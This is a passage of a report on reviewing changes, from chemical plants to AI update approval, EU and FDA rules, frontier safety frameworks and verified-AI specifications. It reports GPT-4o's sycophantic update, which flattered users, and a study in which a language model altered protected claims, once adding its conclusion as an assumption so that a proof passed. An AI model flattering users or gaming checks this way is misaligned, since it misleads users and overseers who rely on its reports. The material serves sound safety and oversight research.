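The evidence that overload weakens change review is anecdotal and comes from consultants and insurers. Their explanation is plausible, but nobody in these accounts compares how often staff bypassed review before and after a company simplified its procedure. A backlog may also come from having too few engineers, in which case shorter forms would hide the shortage.

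#### Software

Many companies now manage change reviews electronically. Paper forms get lost between offices, as Laughland notes, whereas software can show where each request is. Clarke adds that an electronic system open to too many users quickly fills with trivial requests.

One company that Clarke visited had mapped all its safety-critical systems in bow-tie diagrams, which connect the causes of an accident to its consequences through the safeguards in between. When somebody takes one safeguard out of service, the company can see at once which related ones must stay in service. This addresses the combined effect of having several safeguards out of service, at least for those in the diagrams, though Clarke describes the mapping as a mammoth piece of work.

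Software could also help with missing reviews by flagging every work order that looks like a change. A language model might do this better than a keyword search, since fitters describe the same job in many ways. But most work orders are not changes, so many of the flags could be wrong. Suppose a tool catches 90% of changes and wrongly flags 10% of other jobs. Among 1,000 work orders with 75 changes, it would flag about 68 changes and 93 ordinary repairs, and miss about seven changes. An engineer could check the 160 or so flagged orders far more quickly than all 1,000. But a fair trial would have to report the misses and how serious they were, so people would first have to read all 1,000 orders.

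## Rules and evidence on changes to AI systems

AI companies change their products far more often than chemical companies change their plants, because an update costs little and reaches every user within days. The effects are also easier to measure, since a developer can run the old and new versions on the same test cases. This has allowed statisticians to study how much performance a system can lose over a long series of approved changes, which accident records can't show.

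### Bio-creep in medical software

A company can sometimes get a drug approved by showing only that it is not much worse than an existing one. If researchers compare each new drug with the one approved just before it, quality can gradually fall, which statisticians call bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) examines whether the same could happen to diagnostic software that its makers keep retraining.

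They judged each version by its sensitivity, the share of ill patients it correctly flags, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. If *m* stands for either measure, an update is acceptable when

*m*(new) ≥ *m*(old) − *ε* for both measures, and *m*(new) > *m*(old) for at least one.

The margin *ε* lets a developer give up a little sensitivity for a large gain in specificity. In the simulations, *ε* was five percentage points.

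A hypothetical program starts at 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. The first update lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points and raises specificity by 1.25, which is acceptable. The second raises sensitivity by 1.25 points and lowers specificity by 2.5, which is also acceptable. Both measures are now 78.75%, lower than in the version the regulator first approved. After 20 updates alternating in this way, both are 67.5%. Every test result was correct, because each update was acceptable compared with the version before it.

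Bad updates can also pass a test by chance. A test at the usual 5% significance level can wrongly pass one bad update in 20. If a manufacturer submits 20 bad updates, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 64%.

#### Approval policies and error rates

Feng and colleagues compared six policies for approving updates. At the extremes, one policy approved every update and another approved none. Two simple policies tested each new version against either the latest approved version (a rolling comparison) or the first one (a fixed comparison). The last two required a new version to be acceptable against every previously approved version and limited errors due to chance.

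One of these, aACP-BAC, limits the "bad approval count". An approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved version. The policy guarantees that

E[bad approvals in the last *W* time steps] ≤ *α*.

In the simulations, *W* was 15 and *α* was 0.2. The policy gives each new version's test a share of *α*, which becomes available again once the test is more than *W* steps old. Split evenly, *α* allows each new version an error probability of a little over 0.01. The policy compares the new version with earlier ones in order, starting with the oldest, and stops at the first failure. To be approved, a bad update therefore has to pass the first comparison it should fail, and the chance of that is no more than its share of *α*, however many comparisons follow.

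That limit can be too strict for a manufacturer whose software is improving quickly. The other policy, aACP-BABR, therefore limits a ratio:

E[bad approvals] / E[1 + new benchmarks] ≤ *α*.

A benchmark is an approved version that has proved better than the previous benchmark, so a manufacturer earns more room for error by making real improvements. A manufacturer could inflate the number of approvals by alternating between two equally good versions, so Feng and colleagues did not use that number as the denominator. A second ratio limits how often the policy wrongly counts a version as a benchmark.

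#### What the simulations found

Feng and colleagues ran each simulation 50 times. In one simulation, the proposed updates got steadily worse in the alternating way described above. In another, they improved for 15 steps and then alternated between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement. In a third, every update was a large improvement, so the main question was how quickly each policy would approve it.

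| Policy | Steady decline: final sensitivity | Alternating: final sensitivity | Large improvements: average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Approve everything | No better than chance | 71.1% | 79.0% |
| Compare with the latest version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| Compare with all earlier versions (aACP-BAC) | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
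| Compare with all earlier versions (aACP-BABR) | 77.7% | 79.9% | 75.7% |

In the first simulation, comparing each update with the latest version allowed bio-creep, and sensitivity fell by seven points over about nine approved updates. In the second, comparing with the first version did badly because later updates could undo earlier gains and still pass. Comparing with all earlier versions avoided both problems but slowed approval in the third simulation. Feng and colleagues write that the final models in that simulation differed by 4% on average between aACP-BABR and the rolling comparison, but their table shows almost identical final models and a gap of just over one point in the average over the run.

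These are simulations of hypothetical manufacturers, so they show that bio-creep can happen, but not how often it does. The guarantees also assume that patients and data stay much the same. When Feng and colleagues simulated versions whose ranking changed over time, bad updates looked good at particular moments and aACP-BAC approved some of them. Average sensitivity was 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for never updating. They concluded that even with stable data, aACP-BAC and aACP-BABR could not control errors indefinitely without a large loss in average performance. They suggested that experts could fully analyse the software every couple of years, with an automatic policy in between, which is close to revalidation at a chemical plant.

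A follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), addresses data that change over time. Its method uses monitoring data to learn how readily to approve updates, and lets the software decline to make a prediction when performance is doubtful. This is more realistic, but the method's guarantees still require the data to change smoothly, and replacing a hospital's scanner may change the data abruptly.

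### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used to approve only "locked" algorithms in medical devices, and manufacturers needed a separate review for each significant update. In December 2022 Congress wrote an alternative into law, the predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer describes its intended changes when it applies to sell the device, and if FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

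Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan for an AI-enabled device should describe the planned changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely impact. The testing methods include acceptance criteria that the manufacturer sets in advance. These recommendations are not binding, although FDA can refuse to authorise a plan.

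The plan covers only changes that would otherwise need a new application, mainly those that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The manufacturer generally just documents smaller changes, or reports them periodically for the highest-risk devices. A significant change outside the plan still needs a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The plan's wording matters as much as the design specification does for a replacement in kind, because a plan that allowed any "retraining to improve accuracy" would cover almost any change. FDA recommends including only a limited number of changes and describing them specifically (FDA Law Blog, 2025, *Small change FDA's final predetermined change control plan PCCP guidance ditches ML*).

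FDA also wants manufacturers to consider planned changes together. According to Sidley (2023), the agency's 2023 draft asked them to explain how each change affects the others and what the collective impact is. The 2025 guidance keeps the idea of a cumulative assessment. This assessment goes further than the American and European chemical rules on change review, which don't require reviewers to look for interactions. But manufacturers make it before the new versions exist, so it is partly a forecast.

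The acceptance criteria determine whether earlier losses in performance count against later updates. Feng and colleagues mention ContaCT, a program that detects blocked arteries in brain scans with 87% sensitivity. If a plan required every update to reach at least 85%, the total loss could not exceed two points, apart from measurement error. If it required each update to be within two points of the version in use, six updates could reduce sensitivity to 75%. The FDA could prevent this by requiring a fixed minimum in every plan.

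FDA requires a fixed reference in one situation. Many manufacturers get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has changed under a plan, the new device must match the version that existed before those changes, according to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the previous edition of the guidance. Otherwise, any decline in the older device would become part of the baseline for the new one.

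### The European Union's rules

#### Substantial modification

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a similar arrangement for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Before selling one, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If the system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented don't count as substantial.

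This definition refers to the initial assessment, which makes it closer to a fixed comparison than a rolling one. But it applies to "a change", so a provider who looks at ten small updates separately may find that none of them affects compliance. The requirements are also loose enough to hide a gradual decline. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and a provider whose system slips from 90% to 85% in ten steps could argue each time that the level was still appropriate.

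#### When a general-purpose model needs a new report

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, come under separate provisions. Their developers can sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help show that they comply. Its safety chapter covers only the most capable models, which could cause "systemic" harm, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon. Before releasing such a model, a signatory assesses the risks and sends the EU's AI Office a report explaining why they are acceptable. The report must also list foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold.

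The signatory must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the explanation has been "materially undermined". For example, one of the listed conditions may have come true, or the model may have gained capabilities through further training, new tools or more computing power at run time. Serious incidents, new uses and better test methods can also be grounds. If a deliberate change to the model requires a report update, the signatory must finish a full risk assessment before releasing the new version. This rule forbids the equivalent of what Williams did at Geismar, where it reviewed a change after start-up.

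A company must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, even if nobody has noticed a material change, so the reports also cover small changes that each seemed immaterial. It can skip an update if the model has not changed or if it will release a more capable one within a month. Between reports, it must run quicker tests at trigger points it chooses, such as a certain amount of training or elapsed time.

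The list of conditions is probably the best part of this system, since a similar list could have prompted a review of the rising sulphur at Richmond. But the developer writes the list and decides what levels of risk are acceptable.

#### When a model counts as similar to an earlier one

A company can avoid some of this work if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The model qualifies only if the company foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm in question. It must also score no higher than the reference on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error, and have no known differences likely to increase the risk materially. The company may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk, but it must allow a safety margin for uncertainty.

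The exemptions free the company from having to hire outside evaluators, as Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) notes. If the model is similarly safe for every identified risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, it need not publish a summary of its report either.

Suppose a company shows that model B is similar to model A, then that C is similar to B, and so on. If each model scores one point higher than the last on a dangerous-capability test and the company calls every gain minor, the tenth model after A scores ten points above A. The code seems to prevent this, because a reference model must have completed the full risk assessment, and a model that used the exemptions has skipped part of it. The company would therefore have to compare C with A. That is the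 natural reading, though the code does not explicitly forbid chains.

The gap is larger for older models. Any model released before the code was published in July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the full assessment, if the company knows enough about it and has no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. This exception matters less as capabilities advance, because a new leading model will usually score well above anything from early 2025. If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

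### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-documented case of AI changes that may have combined badly is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts.

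OpenAI had built the update in its usual way, by testing many small adjustments separately and then combining them in one model. The adjustments included better use of feedback, users' stored memories and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy once they were combined.

The sycophancy probably arose from the reward signals used in training. OpenAI scores the model's answers on several signals and trains the model to raise the weighted total. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

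An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose that a flattering answer loses one point on the primary signal and gains two on user ratings, and that the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The net score is −0.8 + 0.4 = −0.4, so training discourages flattery. Moving 0.1 of the weight to user ratings raises the score to −0.1, which still discourages flattery. A second such change raises it to −0.6 + 0.8 = +0.2, and training now rewards flattery. A developer who tested either change separately would have seen only a slight weakening of the penalty for flattery.

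However, OpenAI did test the combined model before release. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and launched anyway. The crude oil reviews at Chevron Richmond had a similar gap, as they took place but left out corrosion. Testing the combination is necessary, but it helps only if the tests cover the quality that deteriorates.

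There is also little evidence that the changes combined to produce the effect. OpenAI published its account a week after the release and did not report retraining the model without each change in turn, which would have shown whether one of them was mainly responsible. The user ratings alone might have produced the effect.

OpenAI could undo its change much more easily than a chemical company could undo a plant modification. It altered the model's standing instructions on the Sunday night to reduce the harm, then restored the previous version in about 24 hours. It also promised to test for sycophancy, to let behavioural problems block a release even when user tests look good, and to announce small updates. It concluded that there is no such thing as a "small" launch. The company had expected a fairly subtle update, so a rule requiring review only of material changes might not have covered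 it.

### When developers reassess their models

Leading developers also publish safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities they consider dangerous and the safeguards those capabilities will require. Early frameworks dealt with accumulated training by setting numerical triggers, often based on "effective compute", the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in method.

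OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, called for new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. In May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning, further training that adapts a finished model. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 called for a full assessment if a model had at least four times the effective compute of the last fully assessed one, or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated.

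Anthropic's rule counted earlier changes because it compared each new model with the last one to have had a full assessment, not the last one released. If three successive versions each had 1.6 times the effective compute of the one before, no single step would reach the fourfold threshold. But the third version would have 1.6³, or about 4.1, times the effective compute of the last fully assessed model, so it would need a full assessment. Anthropic measured fine-tuning in calendar time because it had no better way to estimate the effect. This measure was crude, since a company with a larger budget can do far more training in six months, but it was easy to verify that six months had passed.

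These triggers come from policies that have since been revised. By November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025), Anthropic was using version 2.2 of its policy and Google DeepMind version 3.0. OpenAI had replaced its framework in April 2025. Under the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

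In May 2026 OpenAI added a Frontier Governance Framework to apply these practices to Californian and European law. It covers OpenAI's released models and, in some cases, internal use where a model might get round human oversight. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the conditions for an update are a material change in capabilities or new integrations that raise the risk. The whole framework gets a formal review at least once every 12 months.

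A materiality test can cover changes that a compute threshold would miss, such as giving a model access to a company's email, but it depends on the judgement of people who may want to release the model. For companies that have signed the EU code, the six-monthly report now partly replaces the old calendar triggers.

#### Reviews before release

Models can now do harm before they are released. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, training that uses reward signals, while it strengthened safeguards and prepared another version of its Preparedness Framework. The company said that developing and testing more capable models internally had become riskier.

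A developer could address this risk by requiring one review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Each would resemble a pre-startup safety review, because each stage exposes the model to more people and systems.

A change of stage is a good trigger for a review because it is easy to recognise. But a model can also change a great deal within one stage. If researchers keep training a model that staff already use, somebody has to decide when it has changed enough to need another review. A limit on the amount of training since the last review would trigger the next one without relying on anyone to notice the change.

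#### Changes to the framework itself

A company can also make a model acceptable by changing the standard, for example by raising the threshold at which a dangerous capability requires extra safeguards. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026 according to TensorFeed, addresses this. The Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

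These large developers must publish their safety frameworks and review them at least once a year. If one materially modifies its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The count of operations includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages.

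The EU code imposes a similar duty, except that the explanation goes to the regulator. Signatories must record how and why they changed the framework, with a version number and a date, and give the AI Office access within five business days of confirming the change. Publication is the stronger check in one respect, because outside researchers can compare all the versions and see how far a threshold has moved since the first. Neither California nor the code limits the total movement, so a developer could relax the same threshold a little every year, as long as it gave a reason each time and the EU's regulator did not object.

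## Reviewing changes to a verified AI system's specification and world model

Tests show how an AI system behaved in the cases somebody tried. Some researchers want a mathematical proof that covers every case, but a proof needs exact descriptions of the system's surroundings and of what counts as safe. People will have to revise both descriptions, and each revision changes what the proof guarantees.

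### What the guarantee depends on

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a family of designs with three parts. The world model, *M*, is a mathematical description of the environment in which the AI system acts. The safety specification, *S*, is a formal statement of which outcomes in that model are acceptable. The verifier is the tool or procedure that checks a proof that the system meets *S* within *M*.

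In the formal definition, *M* maps each state of the world and each action to a set of possible probability distributions over what happens next. The set can contain more than one distribution because some uncertainties, such as what a bystander will do, have no reliable probability. *S* gives the system a score between 0 and 1 within *M*. The verifier calculates or estimates the score, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range.

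The guarantee is therefore always relative to *M*. A controller may provably keep a vessel below 150°C in a model where the cooling pump never fails, but that proof does not cover a real pump failure. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a system proved to meet *S* over *n* steps will meet it in reality with a probability of at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. With *ε* at 1 in 100,000 and 10,000 steps, even a flawless proof guarantees a probability of only about 90%.

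They want *M* to overapproximate the environment where feasible, which means that *M* should allow everything the environment might do, even if it also allows things the environment never will. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will be below 50, which can be correct without giving the exact value.

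If a system fails verification, its developer can improve the system, raise the limit in the specification *S*, or delete from the world model *M* the failure that blocks the proof. Any of these can make the proof succeed, but only the first necessarily makes the system safer.

### Who may revise the two documents

Dalrymple and colleagues say much more about how to write *S* and *M* than about how to change them later. They think that society should ideally set the risk criteria in *S* by collective deliberation, and that regulators and the public should be able to challenge a developer's assumptions. AI systems could suggest new specifications, criticise proposed ones, and find cases where two candidates lead to different verdicts. For *M*, the options range from models engineers write by hand to models learned from data, and one of the safer options requires subject experts to audit the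 whole model.

The defence of the approach adds that version control and collaborative editing are critical for improving specifications over time. It supports AI assistants that suggest edits to human experts but opposes fully automating the modelling, because a mistaken or scheming AI could then corrupt the model the guarantee depends on.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA, unrelated to the French accident database) is paying for tools to do this work. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes a £59m programme whose aims include a platform to maintain formal world models and specifications. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 thesis for the programme, describes a database that would keep the history of every model, specification and proof, and could reject new entries that lack a proof. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proving, trust will depend increasingly on the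 specifications and assumptions, so people will need to audit these most carefully. The thesis also calls for research into how the people affected could deliberate over acceptable risks, but it does not assign anyone the power to approve a revision.

ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that AI advanced faster than the founders of the Safeguarded AI programme expected, so the agency stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI and concentrated on the tools. Ammann reports that this redirected £18m, and that timely international agreement to put powerful AI behind verified "gatekeepers" now looks less likely. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency also cancelled a planned funding call for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. It is now spending £22m on eight projects that will try out AI-assisted proofs on software and hardware built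 for real use. This is a sensible place to start, but it will produce less experience of revising models of things like chemical vessels. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

Critics doubt that anyone can write a good enough *M* to begin with. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world, and that AI will help with modelling only when it is too late. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that some proposals need biological models far beyond present science. Defenders of the approach concede that it doesn't suit chatbots, and recommend it for subjects that scientists understand well, such as electricity grids and supply chains. The critics don't discuss revisions much, but if they are even partly right, the first version of *M* will have gaps and need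 frequent revision.

### Revisions that preserve the old guarantee

Chemical plants exempt replacements in kind from change review, and reviewers of a verified AI system need a similar exemption to keep up. None of these sources defines one, but the logic of the proofs suggests an exact test for which changes qualify.

Treat *S* as the set of acceptable behaviours, and let *B*(*M*) be the behaviours that can occur when the system acts in *M*. The proof shows that *B*(*M*) ⊆ *S*, meaning that everything that can happen is acceptable. A revision to *S*′ and *M*′ is the counterpart of a replacement in kind if *S*′ accepts nothing that *S* rejected, and *M*′ still allows every behaviour that *M* allowed. Once the verifier proves that the system meets *S*′ in *M*′,

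*B*(*M*) ⊆ *B*(*M*′) ⊆ *S*′ ⊆ *S*,

so the old guarantee still holds. The new proof is essential, because a system that met the old limit may not meet a stricter one.

| Revision | Does it preserve the old guarantee? | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Lower a temperature limit | Yes, after a new proof | Short |
| Add a pump failure to the model | Yes, after a new proof | Short |
| Raise a temperature limit | No | Full |
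| Remove a pump failure from the model | No | Full |
| Assume that a sensor is more accurate | No | Full |
| Retrain a neural network that *S* uses | Unknown | Full |

The last row is there because Dalrymple and colleagues allow specifications to use neural networks for concepts that are hard to define, such as whether an object is a person. Retraining the network can change what *S* means even if its text stays the same.

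This exemption is better than the one for plants in one respect. Each revision that passes the test keeps all the earlier guarantees, so even a long series of revisions can't weaken them. But the test covers only what *S* mentions. A lower temperature limit might lead the controller to vent gas more often, and if *S* has no rule on venting, the proof won't show it. The short review should therefore also check how the system's behaviour has changed.

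### Full review of the other revisions

A revision that loosens *S* or removes behaviours from *M* needs a full review. The steps below are adapted from change review at chemical plants, except those proposed by Dalrymple and colleagues or another source.

The proposer first gives the reason for the revision, the evidence, and the exact versions of *S*, *M*, the system and the verifier. Reviewers then study the outcomes that *S* rejected and *S*′ accepts, and the behaviours that *M* allowed and *M*′ rules out. They can follow the suggestion that AI should find cases on which two specifications disagree, and have it do the same for models. A specific case, such as "the vessel stays at 165°C for ten minutes", is easier to judge than a change in a formula.

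Reviewers should not approve removing a behaviour from the world model just because it has never happened. A valve that has worked without fail on 1,000 days could still plausibly have a failure rate as high as one in about 330 days.

The approver must be independent of the proposer and of anyone who gains from deploying the system. Changes to *S* and *M* also need different approvers. Whoever set the risk criteria should approve any loosening of *S*, because that is a decision about how much risk to accept. Removing a behaviour from *M* is a claim about the world, so an expert on that part of the world should judge it.

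The approver then compares the revision with the first approved *S* and *M*, which serve as a fixed reference. A practical method is to run the verifier on the new system with the original pair and list every original guarantee that no longer holds. To approve the revision, the approver has to accept every loss on the list, including those from earlier revisions. The original *M* may turn out to be wrong, so there must be a way to replace the reference, but only after people with no stake in the pending revision have studied the whole system afresh.

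Before the system runs, somebody has to check that it is the one described in the proof. Dickson asks how anyone could know this, particularly for a product that runs on a distant server, and expects such proofs to need continuous physical inspection. The response in defence of the approach is to use cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. These could show that the software is unchanged, but somebody would still have to inspect the vessel to check that it has the relief valve described in *M*.

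Finally, the approval should expire. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. This is a better default than a temporary clamp's, which stays until somebody removes it. However, repeating the same proof in the same *M* will always succeed, so renewal should require recent evidence that *M* still fits the environment.

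### Two revisions that are unsafe together

Suppose an AI system controls the heating of a vessel that can withstand 10 bar (the figures are invented). The only rule in *S* limits the temperature to 150°C. In the worst fault the engineers considered, the pressure at that temperature would reach 9 bar. *M* also includes a relief valve that keeps the pressure from exceeding 9.5 bar.

One team proposes raising the limit to 170°C to speed up production. The worst fault would then produce 11 bar, but the reviewers approve the change because the original model includes the relief valve. Another team proposes removing the valve from both the vessel and the list of safeguards in *M*, because it has never opened. Its reviewers use the 150°C limit in the original specification, calculate a worst pressure of 9 bar, and also approve.

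| Temperature limit | Worst pressure with the valve | Worst pressure without it |
|---|---|---|
| 150°C | 9 bar | 9 bar |
| 170°C | 9.5 bar | 11 bar |

Reviewers will find each revision safe if they compare it alone with the original documents. The comparison also has to include the earlier revision, so that whichever team comes second will find the 11 bar pressure.

The verifier might not catch the mistake, because *S* mentions only temperature and the controller can provably stay below 170°C with or without a valve. The second revision might even qualify for the short review. If the new model only drops the assumption that the valve will open, it still allows everything the old one did, so the old guarantee about temperature still holds. The reason for accepting 170°C was in the first team's review notes, where the verifier can't use it.

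The remedy is to state the reason in *S*. If the first team's reviewers had added a rule that the pressure must stay below 10 bar, removing the valve would have made the proof fail. If the valve had been removed first, the same rule would have blocked the higher limit. Any revision that removes a safeguard should also get a full review, even if the existing proof still holds.

### Repeated small increases

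A limit can also drift through revisions of the same kind. Suppose that *S* limits the pressure in a pipeline to 50 bar, and a reviewer accepts any increase of up to 2% over the current limit. After six such increases the limit is

50 × 1.02⁶ ≈ 56.3 bar,

or 12.6% above the original. None of the six preserves the old guarantee, so all of them get a full review, but a reviewer who makes a rolling comparison sees only 2% each time. A cap of 5% on the total would stop the third increase, which takes the limit to 53.1 bar. American nuclear regulators use fixed ceilings on risk for a similar purpose.

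The drift is harder to see when part of it is in *M*. Suppose *M* assumes the true pressure may be up to 5% above the gauge reading. To stay below 50 bar, the controller must stop the pump when the gauge reads 47.6. One revision raises the limit by 2%, to 51 bar, and another reduces the assumed error to 1%. The controller can now wait until the gauge reads 50.5, about 6% higher than before. Reviewers who compare each document only with its own original will miss this combined effect, so they should also track a quantity that depends on both, such as the shut-off reading.

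### A specification that drifted

Something like this happened in a real verification project, which Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026) describe in *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development*. They were working on a proof about a controller that pumps water through two connected tanks, using Isabelle, a program that accepts a theorem only if its proof follows from the stated definitions and assumptions. They began with nine files that set out the main claims and left ten proofs unfinished, and they used ChatGPT to look for the missing proofs. The project grew to 16 files, and Isabelle accepted all of them.

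Woodcock and colleagues compared the result with the first outline and found that 16 of the 100 original statements and definitions had changed in substance. The original safety rule required the water to stay below the tank's capacity, but the new one let it reach capacity. The main theorem was supposed to prove that the controller met four requirements, but it now assumed three of them. They call this "theory drift", an accumulation of individually accepted edits that changes the task without anyone deciding to change it.

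The test for preserving a guarantee would have flagged the worst of these edits. The new safety rule is looser because it allows the level to equal capacity, while the old rule required it to be below capacity. Adding an assumption to a theorem rules out behaviours, which is equivalent to removing them from *M*. The test would also have flagged some good edits, such as restrictions on flow that made the safety argument sounder. That seems tolerable when only 16 items in 100 changed.

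The case supports comparing changes with a fixed baseline, since Isabelle had accepted the finished files and only a comparison with the first version revealed the drift. But this is a single project, and the people who ran it also judged which changes mattered. They later completed all ten proofs within the original nine files, but they have not yet proved that the controller's actual operation satisfies the conditions the final theorem relies on.

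### When the environment changes and the model does not

Plant reviewers cannot assess changes that nobody records, a problem that version control largely solves for the specification and world model. At Clairton, workers could start washing valves with pressurised water without leaving a record, but nobody can edit a formal file in a well-run database unnoticed. Version control does not record changes in the environment, however. If the sulphur in a refinery's crude oil rises, *M* will not reflect the change until someone updates it.

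Under the formula for model error, if the chance of error per step rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, the guarantee over 10,000 steps falls from about 90% to 37%, even though *S*, *M* and the proof are unchanged. Dalrymple and colleagues think developers should assume such shifts will happen, partly because powerful AI will itself create new situations. For example, as human drivers get used to self-driving cars, they may drive more aggressively around them.

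The proposed remedy is to monitor the system as it runs and hand control to a simpler, trusted backup if the observations contradict *M*. This works well for events that *M* rules out, but less well for probabilities. If *M* allows a valve to stick once in 1,000 uses and the true rate doubles, the monitor will record about two failures in 1,000 uses instead of one, which could easily be chance. Telling the difference with any confidence would take roughly 10,000 uses.

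With a cautious *M*, the monitor also raises fewer alarms, because few observations can contradict a model that allows almost everything. The guarantee remains valid while the environment stays within *M*'s wide bounds, but the monitor may not raise an alarm until the environment leaves them. Operators could get an earlier warning by tracking how close each important quantity is to its bound and reviewing *M* when the margin shrinks.

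### When revisions outpace reviewers

Until recently, proofs took so much work that people did not revise specifications casually. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system) whose code has a machine-checked proof. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025) puts the original effort at about 12 person-years for 8,500 lines of code. In *Proof Robustness in the seL4 Verification*, Klein and Kolanski (2021) describe change as inevitable and say that updating the proofs adds work. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), re-verifying the kernel after adding a single feature, reply capabilities, took around a person-year.

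Larger specifications make this worse, because the size of a proof grows with roughly the square of the size of the statement, so a statement that is 10% longer needs a proof about 21% longer. Changing the specification can also disrupt proofs that the change was not meant to affect. seL4 already had well over a million lines of proofs when researchers set out to prove that it leaks no information through timing. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) explains that the new property affected so much of the specification that they first developed it as a separate extension.

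AI has since made such updates far less laborious. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes AI agents that maintained proofs about xv6, another operating system kernel, through 26 revisions of its code. The median update took 35 minutes of agent time. The longest, in which the specification itself had changed, took 12.2 hours.

People can't read that fast. The median update changed 2,822 lines of specification and proof, which would take about 14 hours to read at 200 lines an hour (an invented speed). Reviewers can leave the proofs to the proof checker, though. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* counts about 32,000 lines of proof in CompCert, a verified compiler, but only about 4,000 lines that define what programs mean. A review tool should therefore separate statements from their proofs and show reviewers only the statements. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable*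 recommends small components with simple specifications to reduce the effort of proof, and that simplicity would help reviewers too.

These projects show how much work it takes to keep a proof up to date, but not how much it takes to keep a world model accurate. An AI agent can repair a proof overnight, but finding out whether a valve now sticks twice as often still takes thousands of uses.

### When an AI system proposes the revision

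For an AI system that maintains proofs, changing a claim is sometimes easier than proving it. In *CAPRI*, Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026) measured how often a language model changed the claim instead. They gave the model 12 failed proofs to repair under five arrangements, for 180 runs in all. A contract marked the text the model was allowed to change, and a separate program compared the files before and after.

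Isabelle accepted 144 of the results, and six of these had altered protected text. In one case the model had added the conclusion it was supposed to prove as an assumption. All six were among the 69 accepted results from the two arrangements that let the model edit a whole file over several attempts. When the model could edit only the proof, it made no unauthorised changes and produced 29 valid repairs in 36 runs, compared with 31 in the equivalent whole-file arrangement. The sample is small and comes from the researchers' own projects, but the restriction seems to reduce the number of valid repairs only slightly.

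The same separation would suit *S* and *M*. An AI system that repairs proofs should have no permission to edit either document, and one that suggests revisions should submit them for review like anyone else. The system that *S* restricts is a particularly bad choice for proposing revisions, since a looser rule may give it more freedom. A contract checker can enforce these permissions, but it can't determine whether an authorised revision is wise.

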